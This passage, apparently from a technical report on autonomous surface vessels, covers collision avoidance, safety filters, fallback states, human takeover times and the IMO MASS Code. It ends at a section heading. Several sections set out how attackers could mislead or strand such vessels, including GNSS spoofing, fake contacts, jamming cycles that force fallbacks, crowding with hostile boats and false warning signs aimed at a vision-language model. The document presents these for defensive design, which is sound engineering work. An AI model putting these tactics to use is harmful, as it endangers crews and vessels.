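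In a test on the Rhine, the boat waited for a simulated ferry and braked for a simulated rowboat. Docking took 181 seconds, compared with 112 without obstacles, and the boat stayed within about 1.2 metres of its path. Because the obstacles were simulated, the test did not measure how early the sensors would detect real ones. The method never steers around obstacles, so a hostile boat could hold the vessel in place by staying close.

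### When a stand-on vessel should stop holding its course

Under the COLREGs, a stand-on vessel may act some time before it must, so the software has to choose when to act. Turning too early can confuse a crew that is about to give way, but waiting too long can make a collision certain.

Eriksen and colleagues divide the stand-on rule between two layers. The COLREGs planner ignores a vessel that should give way, while the short-term planner is not required to hold course and turns the ship if the other vessel comes too close. This is simple and robust, but when the ship turns depends only on the planner's safety distances. The system doesn't check whether the other vessel has started to give way.

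A large ship that waits until it is obliged to act may be unable to avoid a collision. Suppose a 300-metre cargo ship at 15 knots is holding its course for a small boat that could still turn away 20 seconds before a collision. The ship isn't obliged to act until then, when it is only about 150 metres from the collision point. Under IMO's limits, it can take up to 750 metres to complete the first 10 degrees of a turn with moderate rudder. The ship therefore has to act much earlier, while action is permitted but not yet required. If the small boat is the one holding its course, it is obliged to act once the cargo ship can no longer avoid the collision alone. That happens minutes before the collision, so the boat has plenty of time to turn.

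The software should therefore base its deadline on its own vessel. If $t_c$ is the time to collision and $t_{need}$ is the time the vessel needs to respond and get clear, it should stop holding its course no later than when

$$t_c = t_{need} + m,$$

where $m$ is a safety margin. Before that, it can sound at least five short blasts, the COLREGs signal for doubt about whether another vessel is taking enough action. When it does turn, it should avoid turning to port for a vessel on its port side, because a late but correct turn to starboard by that vessel would bring the two together.

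In *Robust Perception and Navigation of Autonomous Surface Vehicles in Challenging Environments*, Jeong (2024) points out that when a boat meets several vessels at once, considering them one at a time can produce conflicting duties to give way and to hold course. His method groups obstacles by how they move and then looks for an action that is safe for all of them. It achieved an average success rate of 0.927 in congested traffic, 1.2 to 1.7 times the rate of the other methods tested. It still failed in about one run in 14, which is far too often for a vessel without a crew.

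### When a collision becomes unavoidable

A vessel is in an unavoidable-collision state if every manoeuvre it could still make leads to a collision. Formally, these are the states

$$\{x : \text{for every } u \text{ there is a } t \geq 0 \text{ with } |p(t) - p_o(t)| < R\},$$

where $u$ is a sequence of rudder and engine commands, $p$ the vessel's resulting position, $p_o$ the obstacle's predicted position, and $R$ the distance that counts as a collision.

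In the fast-boat example, the USV took 6.3 seconds to move 20 metres sideways. If anything closer than 20 metres counts as a collision, turning no longer helps once the boats are less than about 180 metres apart. If planning and steering take another 7 seconds, the USV must detect the need to turn at about 380 metres. A vessel can also be trapped between two obstacles even if it could have avoided either one alone.

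The label depends on the prediction, and the other boat may still turn away. The USV should therefore keep trying to increase the distance while slowing down to reduce the damage. Braking at an assumed 1 metre per second squared over the last 180 metres reduces the closing speed from 28.3 to about 21 metres per second and the impact energy by about 45 percent.

### How a safety filter works

A safety filter checks each command before it reaches the rudder and engine. If a command could lead to an unavoidable collision, the filter replaces it with the most similar safe command.

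The designer first defines a safety margin $h(x)$ for every state $x$ of the vessel. The states with $h(x) \geq 0$ form the safe set. A filter that acted only when $h$ reached zero would be too late, so a common design, the control barrier function, limits how fast the margin can shrink:

$$\dot{h} \geq -\alpha(h).$$

The function $\alpha$ is zero when the margin is zero and grows with it, so the vessel can approach an obstacle quickly from far away but must slow its approach as it gets closer. If $\alpha(h) = \gamma h$, the margin can never fall faster than $h(0)e^{-\gamma t}$, which never reaches zero. *Multi-Objective Compliance-Integrated Coevolution For Simulated And Real-World Deployment Of Multi-Robot Marine Autonomy* (2026) writes the same condition for a USV as

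$$L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)\,u + \alpha(h(x)) \geq 0.$$

The first term is how the margin changes without the command, and the second is the effect of the command $u$. The filter only has to check whether a command satisfies this inequality, which takes very little computation.

Choosing $h$ and $\alpha$ is difficult because the filter guarantees safety only if the USV can brake as hard as the filter requires. Suppose the USV approaches a breakwater at 18 metres per second and $h$ is its distance from the breakwater minus 20 metres. The condition then limits its speed to $\gamma h$. With $\gamma = 0.2$ per second, the filter allows full speed until the USV is 110 metres away. If the USV can brake at only 1 metre per second squared, it needs 162 metres to stop, so it hits the breakwater at about 10 metres per second.

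With $\gamma$ at about 0.056, the USV can obey the limit, but it starts slowing at a margin of 324 metres, twice its stopping distance. It is better to subtract the stopping distance from $h$, so that the margin accounts for the USV's ability to stop.

Braking may not be enough when the obstacle is moving. If a boat approaches at 10.3 metres per second, even a stationary USV loses margin at that rate, and the filter may find no engine command that satisfies the condition. Some filters therefore include a backup manoeuvre, such as a hard turn followed by a steady course away from traffic. They accept a command only if the backup would still be safe afterwards. If the next command fails the check, the vessel carries out the backup.

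The right backup manoeuvre depends on the vessel. *Least Restrictive Halfplane Control Barrier Functions for an Autonomous Hydrofoil Boat* (2026) develops a filter for a simple vehicle model that always moves forward and has a limited turning rate, and applies it to a hydrofoil boat. Because the modelled vehicle cannot stop, the filter has to keep a safe turn available.

### Filters that look ahead

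A predictive safety filter calculates the margin by simulation. Vaaler, Husa and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation*, combined one with a learned policy that steered a simulated model ship. At each step, the filter solves

$$\min \|u_0 - u_L\|^2,$$

where $u_L$ is the policy's command and $u_0$ is the command the ship will carry out. The solution has to include a full 25-second trajectory that keeps the ship within its speed and power limits and a safe distance from every obstacle. At the end of those 25 seconds, the ship must be in a terminal safe set, a group of states in which a known control law can keep it safe from then on.

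If the policy's command already meets these conditions, the filter leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it makes the smallest change needed to meet them. The researchers penalised changes to the turn less than changes to the thrust, so the ship tends to steer around hazards without slowing down. They report that the filter can also speed up the policy's training. *Digital Twin of Autonomous Surface Vessels for Safe Maritime Navigation* (2024) uses the same type of filter and displays the safe path the filter predicts, which could help a supervisor understand why the vessel has departed from its command.

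A safety filter can prevent collisions without producing good seamanship. *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets* (2026) concludes that adding behaviour based on the COLREGs resolves encounters more efficiently than using the filter alone. The filter therefore works best as the last check on a planner that already follows those rules.

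### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee applies to the situation the filter's inputs describe, which may differ from the real one. Vaaler and colleagues assume that the filter receives the position, shape and velocity of every other ship, and that each ship holds its velocity for the full 25 seconds. A 20-knot boat covers about 260 metres in that time, so if it turns back immediately, it can end up several hundred metres from its predicted position.

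Their method has other gaps. The proof for the terminal safe set covers only a simplified version of the ship's dynamics, and the researchers recommend further checks on the full version. The final safety condition compares the ship's position with where other ships are expected to be after 25 seconds, although those ships will keep moving. The filter can also break its distance limits, with a penalty, so that it always returns a command. This is practical, but a command from the filter doesn't prove that the vessel is safe. The software should report every broken limit to the rest of the system.

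An attacker can use each of these assumptions.

| What the attacker does | Effect on the filter |
|---|---|
| Hides a real vessel | It has no reason to reject a command that leads to a collision |
| Invents a vessel | It replaces a safe command to avoid empty water |
| Falsifies another vessel's velocity | It protects the wrong area of water |
| Falsifies the vessel's own position | It keeps clear of a shoal's false position relative to the vessel |
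| Delays the sensor data | It overestimates the remaining distance |

The filter can override the planner, so both need the same rules for unverified contacts. The previous section recommended that a ship reported only by AIS should never cause a turn towards a charted danger. If the planner follows that limit but the filter treats every contact as equally real, an attacker can still cause such a turn by inventing a vessel that the filter reacts to.

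Small errors and delays are easier to handle, because the designer can add them to the required distance:

$$d_{min} = R + \epsilon + v_c t_d + \Delta.$$

Here $R$ is the clearance, $\epsilon$ the position error, $v_c t_d$ the distance the vessels close during the delay, and $\Delta$ how far the other vessel can stray from its predicted position in that time. For the fast boats, with a 20-metre clearance, a 20-metre position error and data 2.5 seconds old, the total is $20 + 20 + 71 + 6 = 117$ metres, not counting the distance needed for the manoeuvre.

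The safety margin only has to cover position errors that the other checks could miss. No margin is large enough if an attacker can falsify a position by any amount. In the earlier example with a radar fix every three minutes, a slow false drift could reach about 200 metres without an alarm. A filter that keeps the vessel only 100 metres from a charted shoal could then let it run aground. If a channel is too narrow for a 200-metre margin, the vessel needs more accurate position checks before it enters.

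### Real vessels with hostile intent

A boat that sets out to obstruct or ram a USV may pass every check on its identity and position, because the boat is real. It can do harm just by moving in ways the planner doesn't predict.

A hostile boat can hold a steady course until the USV has committed to passing on one side, then turn to the same side. With a sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, it could move 76 metres sideways in under 9 seconds, enough to eliminate the clearance in the Telemetron's crossing trial. The boat can also exploit the COLREGs by repeatedly crossing from the USV's starboard side, which obliges the USV to give way each time.

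Blocking is simpler still, since a boat only has to stop in a narrow channel. If there is no safe way past, a better planner doesn't help, and the USV has to wait, retreat or hand over control.

In crowding, several boats position themselves to limit the USV's options. If the USV has to stay at least 50 metres from other boats, a stationary boat 100 metres away rules out 60 degrees of possible courses. Six boats evenly spaced around the USV at that distance rule out every course except those exactly midway between neighbouring boats. Each gap is 100 metres wide, so even those courses leave no margin for error.

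The planner's response depends on how it predicts the other boats. Most of the methods above assume the most likely motion, usually a constant course and speed. This leaves plenty of room to manoeuvre but fails against a boat that turns late. The opposite approach is to avoid everywhere the other boat could possibly be. After $t$ seconds, a boat with top speed $v_{max}$ could be anywhere within a circle of radius

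$$v_{max}\,t.$$

A 20-knot boat can travel about 50 metres in 5 seconds, 200 metres in 20 and more than 800 metres in 80. Suppose such a boat is in the middle of a channel 400 metres wide, one kilometre ahead of the USV. The boat could reach either side in 20 seconds, while the USV needs 55 seconds to cover the kilometre at 35 knots. A planner that allows for every possible motion would therefore forbid the USV to pass. It would also forbid stopping if its planning horizon is longer than about 97 seconds, because the boat could reach the stationary USV in that time. That leaves only retreat, which a second boat behind the USV could rule out too. In a busy harbour, ordinary traffic would have the same effect.

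A workable compromise is to allow for every motion the other boat could make, but only until the USV can respond. A new radar sweep takes up to 2.5 seconds, the next planning run up to 5 and the steering 2, for a total of up to 9.5 seconds. In that time, a 20-knot boat turning at 2 metres per second squared can end up about 80 metres from its predicted position. The USV should therefore plan to pass at least 100 metres away, and more if its tracker is slow to detect turns. It should also choose a path from which it can still escape whichever way the boat turns.

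Lin and colleagues cite two methods that infer other vessels' intentions to decide whether evasive action is needed, but note that both assume perfect perception and no wind or waves. A hostile boat can behave normally until the last moment, so these estimates are useful mainly as a reason for extra caution. A ship should never reduce its required clearance because another vessel appears to have good intentions.

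### Learned policies and planners

A learned policy can choose a manoeuvre in a single pass through a neural network, without searching through alternatives. Lin and colleagues trained one to control a boat's two propellers and compared it with other learned policies and two conventional methods. They ran 100 simulations at each of six levels of difficulty, with realistic wind, waves and lidar.

| Average travel time | Three boats, no buoys | Five boats, four buoys |
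|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 17.2 s | 22.8 s |
| Predictive control | 18.0 s | 33.6 s |
| Artificial potential fields | 22.4 s | 24.5 s |

Artificial potential fields treat the goal as attracting the boat and obstacles as repelling it. The learned policy generally had the highest success rate. Both conventional methods failed more often than the learned ones, especially in the harder scenarios. In one example with four buoys, boats took turns passing through a gap where following the COLREGs would have been difficult, and the last boat went around.

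The comparison is weaker evidence against predictive control in general than against the version tested. That version chose from only 25 combinations of propeller commands and looked five control steps ahead, far less than the planner on the Telemetron. The boats had a top speed of about 3.3 metres per second and used lidar only up to 20 metres. All the boats in each simulation ran the same system, so the policy was never tested against a human crew or a hostile boat.

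Computing is already a small part of the reaction time, so speed is not a strong reason to prefer a learned policy either. Jeong reports that his optimisation method chose an action in about 61 milliseconds with 30 obstacles nearby.

A conventional planner is much easier to check than a learned policy. After a bad decision, an investigator can list all 225 trajectories that the Telemetron's planner considered, along with the score it gave each one, and find out whether the fault lay in the track, the scoring or the choice of manoeuvres. A learned policy outputs only a command. Lin and colleagues' training reward adds 10 points for reaching the goal, subtracts 5 for a collision and includes a small penalty for breaking the COLREGs, but an investigator can't tell from those values how the trained network will balance safety against progress in an encounter unlike those in its training.

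A policy might still be useful in crowded water, where conventional planners can get stuck. It should propose commands to a safety filter rather than control the vessel, and the filter should use inputs that have passed the earlier checks. The designer should record how often the filter changes a command. If the filter regularly has to intervene in ordinary traffic, the policy isn't ready for use, even if the vessel has never had a collision.

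## Falling back to a safe state and handing over to people

The planner and safety filter can only choose among manoeuvres that the vessel's sensors, machinery and surroundings still allow. Sometimes none of these manoeuvres will keep the vessel within its operational envelope, the stated capabilities and limits within which it may operate. IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* then calls for a fallback state that the designer has defined in advance. The vessel might stop, anchor or follow a safe track until it can resume normal operation or a person takes control.

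### Where each fallback state is dangerous

| Fallback state | What it needs | Where it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Enough speed left to steer | In front of faster traffic, or in a strong current |
| Stop and drift | Open water downwind and down-current | Near shoals, in a shipping lane, or close to hostile boats |
| Hold position | A trusted position and enough thrust | Under GNSS spoofing, or in strong wind |
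| Anchor | Low speed, moderate depth, a seabed that holds, room to swing | In deep water, over cables, or in a narrow channel |
| Follow a safe track | A trusted position and working collision avoidance | Under GNSS spoofing, or when the sensors can't detect traffic |
| Hand over to a person | A working link, a free operator and enough time | At short range, under jamming, or when many vessels need help at once |

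Slowing down is usually the best first response because it gives the system more time in most encounters and is easy to reverse. But even a stationary USV needed 275 metres of warning to avoid the 20-knot boat in the earlier example. A slow vessel also steers poorly because less water flows past its rudder.

A vessel that stops its engines drifts with the wind and current. If it drifts at speed $v_d$ and needs a time $T$ to recover, stopping is safe only if the nearest hazard in that direction is farther away than

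$$v_d\,T.$$

At an assumed drift of 0.5 metres per second, a vessel that waits three minutes for a remote operator needs 90 metres of clear water. If it drifted through one of the three- to four-hour GNSS outages in the Gulf, it would need 5.4 to 7.2 kilometres.

The COLREGs don't excuse a vessel from giving way just because its software has stopped it. A vessel counts as "not under command", and most other traffic must keep clear of it, only if exceptional circumstances have left it unable to manoeuvre. Such a vessel must show two red lights at night or two black balls by day, but boats under 12 metres are exempt, so other crews may have no way to tell that a small USV has failed.

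Holding position keeps a vessel off a nearby shoal if the reported position is true. A slow false drift in the reported position moves the vessel off its spot, just as it takes a moving vessel off its track. Near the coast, the vessel can instead use radar to hold a fixed range and bearing from a charted object.

Anchoring needs neither a position fix nor a running engine, but the vessel has to be almost stationary first. Once anchored, it swings around the anchor, so a 300-metre ship in 30 metres of water, with an assumed 150 metres of chain, needs a clear circle about 450 metres in radius. Anchors can drag, so the system has to keep checking that the vessel is inside the circle.

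A safe track is a route the planner has already checked against the chart, such as a course back to open water. It suits a ship that can't stop quickly or has no safe place to stop. The check covers only fixed hazards, so the ship still has to avoid traffic.

### The drone boat that stalled

In July 2025, a drone boat stalled during a US Navy test off California. Jeans reported for Reuters that officials were still trying to fix a software fault when a second drone boat struck its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water. Rival companies Saronic and BlackSea had built the boats. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of one boat adrift as the other approaches at high speed.

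Reuters presented the collision as one of several setbacks in the programme, not as an attack. The collision still shows why stopping isn't automatically safe. A stalled boat can't move, so it relies on other vessels to detect and avoid it, which the second boat failed to do. People were already working on the fault, but at an assumed 30 knots, a boat covers 460 metres in half a minute, which leaves little time to diagnose software.

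When boats operate as a group, a boat that stops as its fallback becomes an obstacle for the rest. The stopped boat should warn the others, which should slow down and keep clear of the area into which it may drift. Because crashed software may send no warning, the others should also slow down when a nearby boat's regular status messages stop. The boats should authenticate these messages, or an attacker could halt the whole group with a false warning.

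### How long a person needs

While a person takes over, the vessel has to stay safe by some other means. The time this takes is

$$t_{human} = t_{notice} + t_{understand} + t_{decide} + t_{transmit} + t_{execute}.$$

The operator has to notice the alert, work out what is happening around the vessel and choose a response. The command then travels to the vessel, and the rudder and engine carry it out.

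The link itself usually adds little delay. A radio signal relayed by a geostationary satellite, about 36,000 kilometres up, takes at least 0.24 seconds to reach the other end. Sending a picture ashore and a command back takes about half a second, plus the time to process the video. The two fast boats in the earlier example get about 14 metres closer in that half second.

People take much longer. A 2024 experiment by Shyshova and colleagues on highly automated inland vessels, cited in *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025), suggests that takeovers lasting more than 20 seconds are likely even in simplified scenarios. The fast boats close by 566 metres in that time, so a faster link would hardly help.

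*Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* describes an experiment in which 32 gamers and navigators monitored one or three simulated vessels for 5 or 30 minutes, then had 20 or 60 seconds to deal with a critical event. In one scenario the automation detected the event and handed over control, and in the other the participants had to detect it themselves. According to Christensen and colleagues' summary, participants did worse with three vessels than with one. The shorter window also affected the outcome, and the effect was worse without decision-support software.

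Someone away from the controls needs minutes to take over. In *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover*, Wróbel, Formela and colleagues surveyed 47 master mariners in 2025 about being called to the bridge by a junior officer. The captains estimated that in an emergency they needed an average of 2.9 minutes to get there and understand the situation, and some needed up to 10. More experienced captains did not report shorter times. In their most stressful cases, the captains recalled taking about 3.1 of the 8.1 minutes available.

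These are recollections rather than measurements, and they include the walk to the bridge. They apply better to a ship whose small crew rests until the system calls them than to a control centre whose operators sit at their desks. In the most stressful cases, 27 of the 37 captains surveyed found the junior officer's handover effective, but only 18 found the bridge alarms effective. This finding is more troubling, because an operator taking over a ship with nobody aboard would have only the automated information, at least at first.

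An alert should therefore state which contact is dangerous, where it is, how much time remains and what the vessel is doing about it. In five handover sessions that Christensen and colleagues ran, operators wanted a permanent indication of who was in control and preferred short text. They also asked for hazards to be marked in the camera view, because switching between camera and map divided their attention.

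### Encounters that a remote operator cannot rescue

The table combines the takeover times with the encounters worked out earlier. It assumes that the system confirms the contact in 10 seconds and immediately signals for help. The time left for a person ends when the steering must start to respond. The table also assumes that the cargo ship needs IMO's full allowance for a 90-degree turn and, for the longer detection ranges, that the radar is 15 metres up in clear conditions.

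| Encounter | Time left for a person | Takeover in 20 s | Takeover in 2.9 min |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35-knot USV and 20-knot boat, detected at 400 m | None | No | No |
| The same boats, detected at 6,300 m | 204 s | Yes | Barely |
| 15-knot cargo ship and 20-knot boat, detected at 6,300 m | 165 s | Yes | No |
| Two 15-knot cargo ships, detected at 8 nautical miles | 13 min | Yes | Yes |

"Yes" means only that the operator can take control in time, and 20 seconds is an optimistic figure. No remote operator can prevent a collision when a boat appears or turns towards the USV at short range. The onboard planner and safety filter have to handle those encounters, so the vessel should travel slowly enough for them to do so.

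Even in a slow encounter, a late alert can leave the operator too little time to act. If the cargo ship's system waits until the other ship is 3 nautical miles away, the time available falls from 13 minutes to about three. Throughout the encounter, the system should compare the time remaining with the expected takeover time and alert the operator before the two become equal. If it alerts the operator only after its own planner has failed, the operator will often have no useful options left.

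### Jammed links and busy operators

Jamming the data link cuts the remote operator off from the vessel entirely. Schipper and Hijdra (2025), in *Exploration of safety risks in remote controlled sailing*, examined the remote control of inland vessels for Rijkswaterstaat, the Dutch waterways authority. They consider total failure of the data connection a critical risk. They conclude that a competent operator has to stay in the wheelhouse unless the vessel has a reliable autonomous mode that can keep it in a safe position or on a safe track.

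A vessel can detect a lost link by timing the gap since the last regular message from shore and triggering a fallback when the gap exceeds a set limit. At 35 knots, the USV travels 90 metres during a 5-second limit and 540 metres during a 30-second one. A short limit lets brief interference trigger the fallback, but a long one leaves a remotely steered vessel following its last command. A vessel that is avoiding traffic by itself can safely wait longer, and may not need to stop at all when it loses the link.

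A slow link can be more dangerous than a dead one because the operator may steer by old pictures without realising it. If the video is 5 seconds old, the fast boats are about 140 metres closer together than they appear on the screen. Each picture should therefore show its age, and the vessel should reject commands older than a set limit.

Supervising several vessels also adds waiting time. Suppose one operator watches three vessels, each needing five minutes of attention twice an hour. The operator is then busy half the time if the alerts never overlap. An attack can make them overlap, since jamming over a wide area affects every vessel there at once. If each vessel then needs three minutes, the last one waits six minutes before the operator looks at it.

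Staffing based on average workload doesn't account for alerts from several vessels at once. IMO recommends that operators be able to pass alerts for selected vessels to another workstation, and that any abnormal situation affecting more than one vessel count as an alarm. The MASS Code also gives the example of a control centre approved for one vessel, which may need a fresh review before it adds a second. That review could usefully test whether the centre can handle alerts from all its vessels at the same time.

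### A slow assessment and a fast response

Some hazards are hard to recognise from position and speed. A radar or an ordinary camera detector may not distinguish a flag that warns of divers from a small buoy. A vision-language model, a large AI model that answers questions about pictures, can sometimes work out what the flag means, but this takes seconds.

Christensen and colleagues split the job. A fast monitor looks for camera pictures unlike those from normal operation and raises an alert. A vision-language model then chooses one cautious manoeuvre, which the vessel follows until a person takes over. They call the second part Semantic Lookout, and it works as follows:

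1. Software marks which parts of the camera picture are water.
2. It draws short, straight paths ahead of the vessel and removes any that pass too close to something other than water.
3. It numbers up to 15 of the remaining paths and reserves zero for holding position.
4. The model receives the numbered picture and returns a short description of the hazard, what it implies, and the number of one path.
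5. The vessel follows that path at 1 knot, and an operator can intervene with a joystick at any time.

The model can only choose from the paths it is given, which limits the damage from a bad answer. If it takes too long, returns an invalid answer or has no safe path to choose from, the vessel holds position.

The researchers tested this on 40 harbour scenes, ten each of diver flags, people in the water, fires and warning signs. They used AI to add the fires and signs to real pictures. Another AI model scored each written answer from 0 to 1 by comparing it with a human description.

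| Model | Average response time | Score | Gap closed at 28.3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.7 s | 0.83 | 161 m |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 7.1 s | 0.83 | 200 m |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 30.0 s | 0.87 | 850 m |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 59.2 s | 0.87 | 1,676 m |

These models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. The slowest took ten times as long as the fastest, but their scores were so close that the difference could be chance. The last column uses the fast-boat encounter, where even the quickest answer would arrive after the vessels had closed 40 percent of a 400-metre detection range. Models like these can't replace collision avoidance, which has to keep running while they work.

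The errors were mostly failures to recognise small objects. Of the answers about diver flags, 64 percent scored in the lowest quarter of the results, compared with 30 percent for people in the water and 1 percent for fires. The models often misclassified flags and distant swimmers as buoys or clutter. Some answers recommended slowing down or keeping clear without identifying the hazard, so an operator could wrongly assume from a sensible-sounding answer that the model had identified it.

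Choosing a path was harder than describing the danger. At least 11 people judged the paths in each scene, and a path counted as acceptable if 60 percent of them approved of it. The best model, using the majority of three answers, chose an acceptable path in 27 of the 40 scenes and an unacceptable one in the other 13, about a third. Always holding position was acceptable in 18 scenes, and always taking the path farthest to starboard was acceptable in 20. The uncertainty ranges overlap, so the model's advantage is plausible but not well established.

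The researchers simulated the vessel's subsequent movement in the ten fire scenes. After 60 seconds, the chosen path had taken the vessel an average of 3.5 metres farther from the fire, while keeping course had brought it 4.3 metres closer. Holding position, by definition, left the distance unchanged. The gain is small partly because the vessel moves at only 1 knot.

Five trials on the water, all with a diver flag, showed that the parts work together on a real vessel. A person triggered each alert by hand, so the trials didn't test whether the fast monitor would have detected the flag. After each alert, the model took about 30 seconds to respond, and then an operator took over and docked the vessel.

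Waiting 30 seconds creates another problem, because the system fixes the candidate paths on the chart when the alert begins and doesn't update them. Another boat moving at 20 knots travels about 310 metres in that time and may end up on the chosen path. The safety filter should check the path against current radar and camera data before the vessel starts along it, and keep checking until a person takes over.

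The joystick deserves the same scrutiny. The system combines the autonomous command $\tau_m$ and the operator's command $\tau_h$ as

$$\tau_d = (1-\alpha)\,\tau_m + (0.5 + 0.5\,\alpha)\,\tau_h,$$

where $\alpha$ rises from 0 to 1 as the operator takes over. When $\alpha$ is 0, an operator who commands an equal and opposite thrust only halves the autonomous one, so the vessel keeps pushing the wrong way. The gradual change makes for a smooth handover in ordinary use, but an emergency override should cut off the autonomous command at once.

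An attacker could also exploit the model's ability to interpret signs by displaying a false warning or a diver flag where there are no divers. Limiting the model to a few short, slow paths keeps the consequences small. A warning sign should never be enough to make the vessel cross shallow water or pass close to another boat.

### What the MASS Code asks for

The MASS Code is voluntary, but IMO wrote it so that it could later become mandatory. In May 2026, IMO invited governments to apply it from 1 July. Under the road map that IMO's safety committee agreed in June 2025, the committee would use its December 2026 session to plan a period of gathering experience with the code. A mandatory code would then enter into force in January 2032.

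It covers cargo ships under SOLAS, the main international convention on ship safety, and their remote operations centres. It excludes cargo high-speed craft, warships and other government ships in non-commercial service, so it doesn't apply to the Navy's drone boats. IMO also invites governments to apply it to vessels under 500 gross tons as far as practicable, and small commercial USVs are covered only by that invitation.

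The MASS Code distinguishes the limits of a single function, which it calls the operational design domain, from the operational envelope of the whole ship. A failure in one function therefore doesn't always require a fallback. The examples in this table are invented.

| State | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded | One function is outside its limits, but the ship is still within its envelope | GNSS fails, and radar fixes are accurate enough to continue |
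| Fallback | The ship can't stay within its envelope and enters a predefined state | Radar fixes fail too, and the ship anchors |
| Unsafe | The ship is outside its envelope and not in a fallback state | The anchor drags towards rocks |

If the fallback state fails, the ship must switch to a contingency plan. It should also notify its crew and remote operators when it is entering a fallback state, and raise an alert if it can't.

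Each autonomous function should be able to detect whether it is operating within its limits. A jammed GNSS receiver is easy to detect, but recognizing a spoofed one takes the independent checks described earlier, such as radar fixes.

IMO also asks designers to plan for foreseeable events that affect several systems at once, not only single failures. Protection should consist mainly of independent layers, with more layers where the risk is greater. Some ships may need several independent fallback states. Holding position and following a safe track aren't independent if both rely on the same GNSS receiver. Anchoring is a better backup to either if the water is shallow enough.

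The MASS Code calls for ways to detect intrusion or interference and to stop a cybersecurity incident in the communication system from spreading to every other system. If someone compromises the remote operations centre, a separate mechanism should cut off its communications and control. The ship should then enter a fallback state or accept control from another secure location. If a security incident breaks the link, the ship should stay in a suitable fallback state until secure communication returns.

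The link should keep its full capacity after any single failure, send the most important data first when capacity drops, and carry only data from authenticated sources. An override should be simple to use and independent of the system it controls, and it should let a person take control immediately. One human master must be responsible for the ship at all times, but may be ashore.

None of these provisions sets a takeover time in seconds or minutes. Operators should have "ample time" to understand the situation, and the MASS Code lets the designer and the approving authority decide what that means. By contrast, it requires data to be stored for at least 30 days. Someone assessing a ship should therefore ask for the assumed takeover time, the evidence for it, and a demonstration that the ship can stay safe for longer than that without help.

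Under another provision, the people responsible for the ship should always be able to take over autonomous functions without risk to the task. No fast vessel could meet this literally in a close encounter. A more workable reading is that the envelope should keep the ship out of situations where its safety depends on a takeover that nobody could complete in time.

UR E26, a rule on the cyber resilience of ships from the International Association of Classification Societies, applies to new ships contracted since July 2024. If a cyber incident stops a system from doing its job, the rule requires the system to fall back to a minimal-risk condition, a stable state that reduces the danger. This can mean stopping the system, disconnecting it, or transferring control to another system or a person. The right choice depends on the phase of the voyage, since a steering computer that shuts itself down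 cleanly in a narrow channel may leave the ship heading for the bank.

### When an attacker triggers the fallback

An attacker can force a fallback by creating the conditions that trigger it. Jamming GNSS or the link, flooding the tracker with false contacts, or surrounding the vessel with boats can push it outside its operating envelope. None of these attacks has to sustain a deception for long, so they are easier than most of the deceptions described so far. The attacker can also choose where the fallback happens, such as in a shipping lane, where the current runs towards a reef, or where people are waiting in boats to board the vessel.

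A designer can't remove the possibility of a forced fallback, because a vessel that carried on after losing its sensors would be worse. The aim is to make a forced fallback as harmless as possible. The planner should keep a list of the fallback states that are safe at the vessel's present position, and check the planned route for stretches where no fallback state is safe.

In such a stretch, continuing for a few minutes can be safer than stopping. A vessel doing 10 metres per second crosses a 3-kilometre channel in five minutes. If it lost GNSS at the entrance, its estimated position would be off by 45 metres by the far end, given the inertial error assumed earlier. If the channel leaves enough room for that error and the radar still detects traffic, the vessel can continue to open water and stop there. If the channel is too narrow, the vessel needs another position source before it enters.

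The fallback response should match what the vessel has lost. If only the communications link fails, the vessel can slow down and continue on its own, but it must be much more cautious if it loses both radar and camera. If the vessel is designed to stop for every fault, an attacker can stop it by causing whichever fault is easiest.

If the vessel leaves fallback and resumes its route as soon as a GNSS signal returns, an attacker can jam GNSS, wait for the fallback, and then supply a false position that the vessel will accept. The system should compare the returning position with radar fixes and an inertial estimate before using it. If the system also requires five undisturbed minutes first, an attacker can keep the vessel in fallback indefinitely by jamming for a few seconds every four minutes. A remote operator, or a reduced mode that doesn't use GNSS, can break that cycle.

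Repeated fallbacks in the same area are evidence of an attack. After the second or third, the vessel should head for safer water instead of returning to its route, if it can do so without the affected sensor. This matters more for a USV near hostile boats than for a cargo ship in open water, because every stop gives the boats time to catch up.

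## Testing the system against attack and delay

Testers first write down what the attacker can do, which inputs the attacker can reach, and what counts as a pass for each hazard. They then test the components separately, the complete navigation system in simulation, and finally the vessel at sea. If they set the pass conditions after seeing the results, they can easily choose limits that the vessel happens to meet.

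Researchers have often skipped most of this testing. Porres, Azimi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Verification and Validation of AI Navigation Algorithms*, reviewed 132 papers from 2010 to 2020 on navigation and collision avoidance. In 86 of them, the researchers tested their algorithm in simulation with only 1 to 12 scenarios. Three papers used a real or model boat, and the other 43 contained no tests. The review is six years old, and most of the automated methods described below are newer.

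### What the attacker can do and reach

A threat model specifies where the attacker is, what they know, how many inputs they can falsify at once, and for how long. Without one, a claim such as "resists spoofing" means little. For example, the attackers who steered a simulated ship with fake AIS contacts already had access to its network and could read its planned route.

| Where the attacker is | Inputs within reach |
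|---|---|
| Within radio range | GNSS, AIS, radar echoes, the data link |
| In view of the vessel | Camera pictures, and the movements of real boats |
| On the ship's network | Any unprotected data between sensors, planner and rudder |
| At a supplier or developer | Training pictures, software updates, charts |

The guidelines on cyber risk in autonomous shipping from iTrust (2023), a centre at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, can help testers complete the list. They cover the shore control centre, the communication links, the navigation system, and the controller for engines, anchoring, stability and cargo. They include weather monitoring in the navigation system, and testers could easily overlook it. A false forecast of the current, for example, would weaken the check that compares the GNSS position with a predicted one.

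iTrust rates each risk with a method that draws on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, and adds a checklist for regular inspections. The guidelines are voluntary, and they focus on remotely controlled ships with nobody aboard. They warn that such ships can't judge when their own autonomy is failing, so operators have to keep watching for problems. A checklist can establish which protections a ship has, but the ship could have all of them and still turn too late.

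### Letting a team play the attacker

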